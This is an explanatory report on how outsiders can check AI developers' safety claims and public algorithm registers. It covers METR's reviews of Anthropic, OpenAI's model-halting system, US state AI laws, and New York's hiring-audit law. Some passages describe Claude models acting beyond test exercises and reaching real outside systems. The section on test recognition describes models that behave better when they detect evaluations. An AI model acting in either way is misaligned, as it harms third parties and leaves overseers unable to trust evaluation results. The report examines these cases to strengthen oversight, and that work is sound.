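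Three weeks later METR published a high-access assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The group again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before, while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Closer access didn't stop METR from publishing conclusions that could embarrass the company.

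According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had kept the right to redact any non-public information, and said it was protecting details that could help other developers move faster. The claim that Anthropic had no veto was still accurate in a narrow sense, because METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR had also negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders can use that list to decide what to ask next.

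Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that producing better evidence is more urgent than auditing the claims. Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. By that standard, the redactions in November were a serious loss, even if METR's conclusions were right.

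Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

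The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can end it if it dislikes the findings, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. The objection about independence is also serious, but METR's record is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. A law could address both objections by giving evaluators a right of access and setting rules on conflicts of interest.

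*Frontier AI Auditing*, by the auditing institute AVERI, proposes four assurance levels that help rank these arrangements. METR's October review was probably close to the lowest level, because METR had only the company's own report. Evaluators with almost as much access as employees should rank higher, because they can check a written claim against internal records. They would still struggle to find a training run that the company was determined to hide, because they would be using systems the company controls.

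### Incidents as evidence

Incident reports are useful because they record what a model actually did. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does, and the safeguards Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

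Nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 per cent. That rate is too high to dismiss as a fluke under those conditions, and it counts against any claim that the model reliably stays within its instructions. It doesn't show how often a customer would see such behaviour, because most customers don't ask for a cyberattack on a simulated network and would be using a model with its safeguards on.

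Anthropic's search of its own records shows how hard it is for a developer to be sure it has found every incident. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found this set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, before METR had read any of them.

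The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging but doesn't prove much about how many incidents the search would miss. A method that caught only 47 per cent of incidents would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about the four before it ran the search. For a stronger test, METR could hide some invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, much as known errors can be inserted to test human reviewers in a benefits office.

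Using another company's model for part of the review would also be worthwhile, because a Claude model may share the blind spots of the Claude models whose behaviour it is judging.

### Halting a model within 35 seconds

Some safety claims are much more precise than "the risk is low". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company contains and monitors its models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research computers. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene".

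The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and it covers only the time after the decision to stop a model. It leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. If a monitor took 10 minutes to raise an alarm and staff took another 20 to agree on a halt, the model would have kept running for more than half an hour. In one case, OpenAI doesn't wait for a human decision. It stops a training job automatically if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

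The claim is also about the model's output, and a program that the model started earlier might keep running after that output stops. The claim covers research workloads, which are different from the service that ChatGPT's customers use.

An outsider could test the claim without learning anything about how the models work. The test would need:

- a complete list of running jobs, which the tester can compare with an independent record such as the computers' power use, because a halt system can't stop a job that it doesn't know about;
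- halts at times and on jobs that the tester picks at random, without warning the staff on duty;
- two clocks, one starting when the tester stages a suspicious event and the other when somebody decides to intervene;
- a check on whether anything the model had started continues after its output ends;
- some trials with other systems switched off, since OpenAI says that Control Room keeps working when they fail and that output stops if Control Room itself goes down.

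If 60 such halts all took less than 35 seconds, the true share of late halts could still be as high as about 5 per cent. With 300 halts, the limit would fall to 1 per cent. Interrupting 300 large jobs would be expensive, but OpenAI says it can also pause jobs, and most trials could use small ones. Large jobs need testing too, because a system that works on ten machines may fail on ten thousand.

A test like this would show only that OpenAI can stop a model quickly once it wants to. It is harder to check whether OpenAI would want to if stopping meant losing weeks of work or falling behind a competitor. A record of past halts, with what prompted each one and how long staff took to decide, would be better evidence of its willingness than any drill.

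### What the law requires developers to disclose

Three American states have made some voluntary disclosures mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

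Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This law may prove the most important of the three for checkers, because publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it, and an audit can check.

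An early complaint under SB 53 shows that outsiders can use published documents alone to challenge a developer's compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI had rated the model as high risk but didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

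OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. This doesn't show that OpenAI's reading was wrong, but it seems reasonable, since a company can always comply with its own rule if it interprets the rule on the day it applies it.

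Penalties under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars, and the California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, identified the law's main weakness, which is that a company can "adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice. A developer with a demanding plan is therefore more likely to break the law than one that has promised very little.

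A scorecard that marks companies only against their current voluntary commitments could give a company a better mark for dropping a difficult one. Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's list that includes two changes of this kind at Anthropic. The company removed commitments to slow or stop development on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, and it wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Scorers can avoid this problem by keeping old promises on the list and marking each as kept, broken, unproven or withdrawn, with the date.

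Lawsuits are another way to get internal evidence. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks from the public and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If the case gets far enough, the state could, like the patients suing Cigna, obtain internal documents that no journalist or voluntary evaluator would see.

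### What carries over from public registers

Comparing versions works at least as well for AI developers as for government agencies, because developers publish so much. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in its cybersecurity tests were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". In its September assessment, the company retreated from that position and judged that the models' behaviour had been misaligned, because they had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A checker who had only the letter would have a much milder account of the incidents.

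The rise in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" is another useful comparison, as is the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's automated filters, disclosed in the same August report. Earlier statements about that safeguard had been wrong for months without the company noticing. When a company discloses a fault like this, its old safety reports are worth rereading to see which claims depended on the part that failed.

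Staff testimony can also help check developers' claims, though the same caution applies about what staff can know. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey applies to surveys of caseworkers too. People find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work or what it could do unaided, so asking about a particular task they did last week will probably produce better evidence than asking about the model in general.

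The biggest disadvantage in checking a developer's claims is having no right to request its records. A government tester that holds some of those records may refuse to release them on commercial or security grounds. Evaluators' access depends on contracts whose terms can differ between reviews, so a checker should read the terms before comparing results.

Because there are few leading AI developers, an evaluator can ask all of them the same questions. This makes the companies easier to compare than when each writes its own report to its own plan. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that came close to this, which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

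But the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of models. Developers use some models internally before release, or without ever releasing them, and outsiders can't test these models or even be sure they exist. Anthropic's risk report refers to one only as "Model 2". An evaluator who wants to rule out other unreleased models needs a complete account of the company's computing.

### Models that recognise tests

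Unlike a welfare model, which gives the same score whether or not an auditor is watching, a language model may behave differently if it detects clues that it is in a test, such as an artificial company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. Its developers may not have intended this, as Volkswagen's engineers did. They may train a model on tasks that resemble safety tests and reward good behaviour there, without knowing whether it will behave as well elsewhere. Anthropic lists among the limits of its misalignment argument that its models may detect tests more often than it believes.

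Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then:

*failure rate in tests = (1 − r) × failure rate in ordinary use*

If a model recognises 80 per cent of tests as tests and never fails those, a true failure rate of 10 per cent will appear as 2 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model will recognise 80 per cent of those too. If 300 tests produced no failures, only about 60 of them would be informative, and the true failure rate could be as high as 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

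Estimating *r* is difficult. Testers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions a test, which is one reason METR's access to visible reasoning was useful. This count is a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Testers can also give the model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once made to look like ordinary work. If it behaves better with the signs, its other test results probably make it look better behaved than it is.

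A model that believes it is in a simulation may also take risks that it would avoid in a customer's network, because it thinks nothing is at stake. In the four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they did real damage partly because they gave too little weight to evidence that this was untrue. A tester therefore can't assume that a bad result in a simulation would be worse in real use, or that a good result would be repeated there.

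A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, and the best way around this is to examine records of real use, which show how it behaved in actual work whatever it guessed. An evaluator inside the company could draw a random sample of sessions in which staff gave a model real work, have people who don't know the test results judge its behaviour, and compare the failure rate with the one from the tests. Privacy would be harder to protect with customers' sessions, but a developer could start with its own employees' sessions, where the models often have the most access to important systems.

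## Making checks work across thousands of systems

There are only a few leading AI developers, so an evaluator can spend weeks on each. The US federal inventory has 3,611 entries and the Dutch register more than 1,300, far too many to investigate each one thoroughly. At that scale, a checker has to consider what each method costs, what legal power it needs and whether it still works when the organisation being checked resists.

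Few organisations publish what their checks cost, and the available figures come from different countries and years. The half-hour in the table is the limit Wright and colleagues (2024) set in *Null Compliance* for students searching employers' websites for audits.

| Method | Reported cost | Power needed | If the organisation resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a register entry | Three to five hours for UK officials to write one | A duty to publish | It can leave the system out or write vaguely |
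| Search for a document that the law says a company must post | Up to 30 minutes per search | A duty to publish | Silence is hard to interpret |
| Request records | Up to 24 hours of official time before a UK central department can refuse | An FOI law, which seldom covers companies | Works slowly; an appeal can take years |
| Inside audit | €35,000 for Deloitte's work on Amsterdam's welfare model | Consent, a contract or a right of entry | Works only with a right of entry |
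| Compare a service's answers with the original model's | Less than $1 per service in 2024 | None, though terms of use may forbid it | Works unless the seller recognises the test |
| Give reviewers known errors | No figure available | Consent or a regulator's order | Fails without an order |
| Hash the live files on a surprise visit | No figure available | A right of entry | Catches a swapped file, but not a second system |
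| Zero-knowledge proof | 70 to 95 times the computing needed to run the model | A contract or a legal duty | Proves which model answered, and nothing about how people used the answer |

Most of the cheap methods depend on what the organisation chooses to publish. Methods that work even when the organisation resists usually require legal power, except for tests of services that anyone can buy. A regulator should therefore run cheap checks on every system, such as using software to find blank fields and copied paragraphs, and run expensive checks only on a sample. At Deloitte's price, auditing every entry in the US inventory would cost about €126 million, while auditing a sample of 59 would cost about €2 million.

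### Random inspection

If 5 per cent of the entries in a large register are false, an inspector who checks 59 entries at random has just over a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. This is because the chance that *n* random checks all miss the false entries is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 59.

The number hardly depends on the size of the register, unless the register is small. Take one with 157 records, a little larger than the UK's was in summer 2026, and suppose that eight are false. If an inspector checks 48 records, 109 remain unchecked, and all eight false ones have to be among them to escape. The chance of that is:

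*(109/157) × (108/156) × … × (102/150) = 0.0497*

So 48 checks are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. They are also nearly a third of the register.

If only 1 per cent of entries in a large register are false, rather than 5 per cent, an inspector needs 299 checks instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding one. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If they recognise only half, they need 119 checks at the 5 per cent rate.

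Someone outside the organisations should draw the sample after the register entries are final. Inspectors can add systems that look risky, but if they chose only those, organisations could predict which entries were safe to falsify. To find unregistered systems, inspectors could pick offices or software invoices at random and check that every system they find is in the register.

One false entry is enough to show a government that it has a problem, but it may not deter the next organisation from lying. With 59 checks among 3,611 entries, each entry has only a 1.6 per cent chance of inspection. For an organisation that cares only about money, lying pays when:

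*gain from lying > chance of inspection × chance that the inspector notices × penalty*

Suppose a false entry saves a company €20,000 and inspectors detect half of the false entries they check. If an entry has a 1.6 per cent chance of being inspected, the penalty would have to exceed about €2.4 million for lying to lose the company money on average. If inspectors checked one entry in five and detected 80 per cent of the false ones, a penalty of about €125,000 would be enough.

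Real organisations also worry about their reputation, and many would tell the truth without inspections. Fines work less well on government agencies, because a fine mostly moves public money from one budget to another. An agency may be more afraid of losing funding for the system, or of a named official having to explain the false entry to parliament.

### New York's hiring law

New York City tried to regulate hiring software largely by having employers report on themselves. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers certain tools that score or sort applicants. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and notify applicants.

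*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main measure with a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but the city's law sets no minimum.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 of these employers had both.

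The study can't show that any particular employer was breaking the law just because the students found nothing posted, so it doesn't show that about 95 per cent of the employers were. An employer might have posted nothing because it used no such tool, had never heard of the law or was still looking for an auditor. It might have posted an audit where the students didn't find it, or sent notices only to people who applied. Or it might have had an audit and hidden the result.

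The hardest explanation to rule out is that the employer had decided the law didn't apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, and outsiders can't see how much weight each one gives the output. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

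Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A researcher can count the employers that have complied but can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

The published audits are also a poor guide to the tools in use. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to post it, since it could help applicants sue under federal law.

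The city's enforcement didn't make up for these weaknesses. The state comptroller audited the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

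Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies reviewed had published audits that researchers had already found. The review therefore provided no evidence about employers that hadn't published audits. The agency told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't very reassuring because the agency had barely looked for any.

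The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. Suppose an employer expects publishing a bad audit to cost it $50,000 in legal trouble. If inspectors noticed only one violation in 17, the expected fine would be about $32,000 even if the city inspected every employer every year, so hiding the audit would still be cheaper. If inspectors noticed half of all violations, inspecting one employer in five would raise the expected fine to almost $55,000. (The city's true record may be better than one in 17, because the 17 are only potential violations.) New York would probably gain more from training its inspectors than from raising its fines.

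The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including using interviews and software demonstrations. It cited limited resources in refusing to set up a way to find violations without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively. The comptroller found that the agency did have this power, and the agency's reply about resources suggests the comptroller was right.

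A better law would make every employer above a certain size file a short declaration each year. The employer would state that it uses no such tool, uses one that it considers exempt, or uses one that is covered, with a link to the audit. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and an inspector could check an employer's claim that it uses no tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the regulator before using a tool. That would put the audits in one place but still wouldn't reveal employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt.

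New York City has a similar problem with its own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports concern that the city relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A spokesperson replied that the latest annual list included a record number of tools, but a record count doesn't show how many are missing.

### Britain's budget control

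The UK's spending rules make a team promise an ATRS record before it receives money for a tool, which gives departments a stronger incentive than New York's employers have. The team has to ask for the funding, so the government doesn't have to find the tool first.

The weakness is that the team can get the money before it publishes the record. In his or her answer in Parallel Parliament, the minister describes the standard as a policy mandate rather than a legal requirement, and mentions no penalty for a team that takes the money and never publishes. The government could fix this by holding back the last instalment until the team publishes the record.

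If officials keep a list of the promises, checkers could also compare it with the published records to see which teams are late. This would be much more reliable than estimating the number of missing systems from the overlap between two unrelated lists. The list wouldn't cover older tools, but a checker could request it now, without any change in the law.

### The EU's database

In New York, an employer could exempt itself and say nothing. The EU's AI Act fixes part of this problem. Providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, must register high-risk systems in a central database. High-risk uses include some in schools, policing and the management of workers. A provider can decide that a system used in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but it must still register the system.

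The European Commission proposed abolishing this duty for self-exempted systems, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments refused, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment they adopted in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, keeps the duty but removes two fields from the form. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these were for a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk and for the EU countries it was in.

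A reader will still see which legal exemption a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. This saves providers little work, because they must still write a full assessment and show it to national authorities on request. Outsiders lose more than providers gain. For example, Das and colleagues could catch the US Justice Department reusing one justification only because the US inventory published the reasons.

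The amendment also made it unclear when registration begins. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but it didn't postpone the separate article on registration. According to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, registration appears to have slipped to the second half of 2027, but that article could mean companies still had to register by August 2026. The later date is probably the more workable reading, since the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system.

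Many systems may stay out of the database for much longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system without new obligations. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A benefits office's fraud model could therefore run unregistered until then, and a private company's older system might never be registered.

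Once the database is in use, it may help checkers most by collecting two accounts of the same system. Public authorities that use high-risk systems should register too, according to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, while other users may do so voluntarily. An authority has to link its entry to the provider's and summarise its own assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. If a city says that it uses a system and the provider says that it has withdrawn it, one of them is wrong. Checkers won't be able to compare accounts for most private employers, because they don't have to register.

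### Keeping old versions

Each entry in the EU database must include an unambiguous reference that makes the system traceable, so researchers should not have to do the matching that Das and colleagues had to do for the US inventories.

An identifier doesn't preserve earlier versions of an entry, though. The Act requires providers to keep their information up to date, but the list of required fields doesn't include earlier versions. Under the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, providers should register any substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's purpose. A provider that planned from the start to retrain its model every month might therefore never have to record a new version.

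New York has no central archive of audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors there often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers saved permanent copies, but they lost one audit that disappeared before they had preserved it properly. Six people spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 116 audits, an average of at least an hour or two per audit.

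A regulator could avoid much of this work by giving every system a permanent identifier, as Das and colleagues recommend, and by assigning a new version number whenever a model is retrained or a threshold changes. It should also keep old entries visible, including those for retired systems.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

A complaint system is much cheaper than inspections, but it works only if people know something has gone wrong and can reach the right office. Rejected applicants in New York seldom know whether software scored them. When the state's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the responsible agency. In one case, staff told the caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt report that the city hadn't examined why it received so few complaints, and that it declined a recommendation to find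 out.

Regulators elsewhere could cheaply copy these test calls to find out whether they receive few complaints because few people have a problem or because complaints are getting lost.

Employees are often better placed to report a false statement, since they may know that a tool is unregistered or that nobody reads the files it flags. Suppose a false entry has a 1.6 per cent chance of being inspected and a 10 per cent chance of being reported by an employee. If the two are independent, the chance that it is reported or inspected is 1 − (0.984 × 0.9), or about 11 per cent, which is about seven times the chance from inspection alone.

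To report false statements, employees need legal protection and an office outside their own organisation that will act on a precise tip, such as the name of an undisclosed system. Tips help inspectors find false statements, but they can't replace random inspection. They come only from places where somebody was willing to speak, so they don't show how common false statements are.

### Cost, security and box-ticking

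New York's agency had a fair point about its limited resources. Many systems sort post or answer parking questions, so a full audit of every one would be a poor use of money. An annual audit is easier to justify for the few large developers that Illinois will cover. Everyone else could submit a short declaration, and inspectors could visit a random sample of them. This would cost much less, and most of the money would go on the visits.

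The security objection is strongest for police and border systems, where public details could help people avoid detection. The EU will put entries for these systems in a non-public section of the database that only the Commission and national market surveillance authorities can see. That is a reasonable compromise if those authorities inspect the entries, but the public will have no way of knowing whether they do. The authorities could publish how many entries the section contains, how many they inspected and how many were wrong, without describing any system.

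Box-ticking is the most serious of the three objections, because an organisation can follow a reporting rule fully and still tell readers very little. New York's audits of tools that score applicants compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. If the top 200 applicants are 130 men and 70 women, though, women get interviews at only 0.54 times the rate of men.

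Gerchick and colleagues recommend measures that reflect how employers actually use the scores. A form can also require facts that an inspector can verify, such as the cutoff in use and the number of people above it, instead of a description of the employer's commitment to fairness. Some employers would still treat the form as paperwork, but they would have to give a specific number that an inspector could compare with the hiring records.

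Even a weak rule can change what organisations do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of the law. This may have made its hiring fairer or less fair, depending on how its managers choose people without the software, and the law doesn't require employers to report on that.
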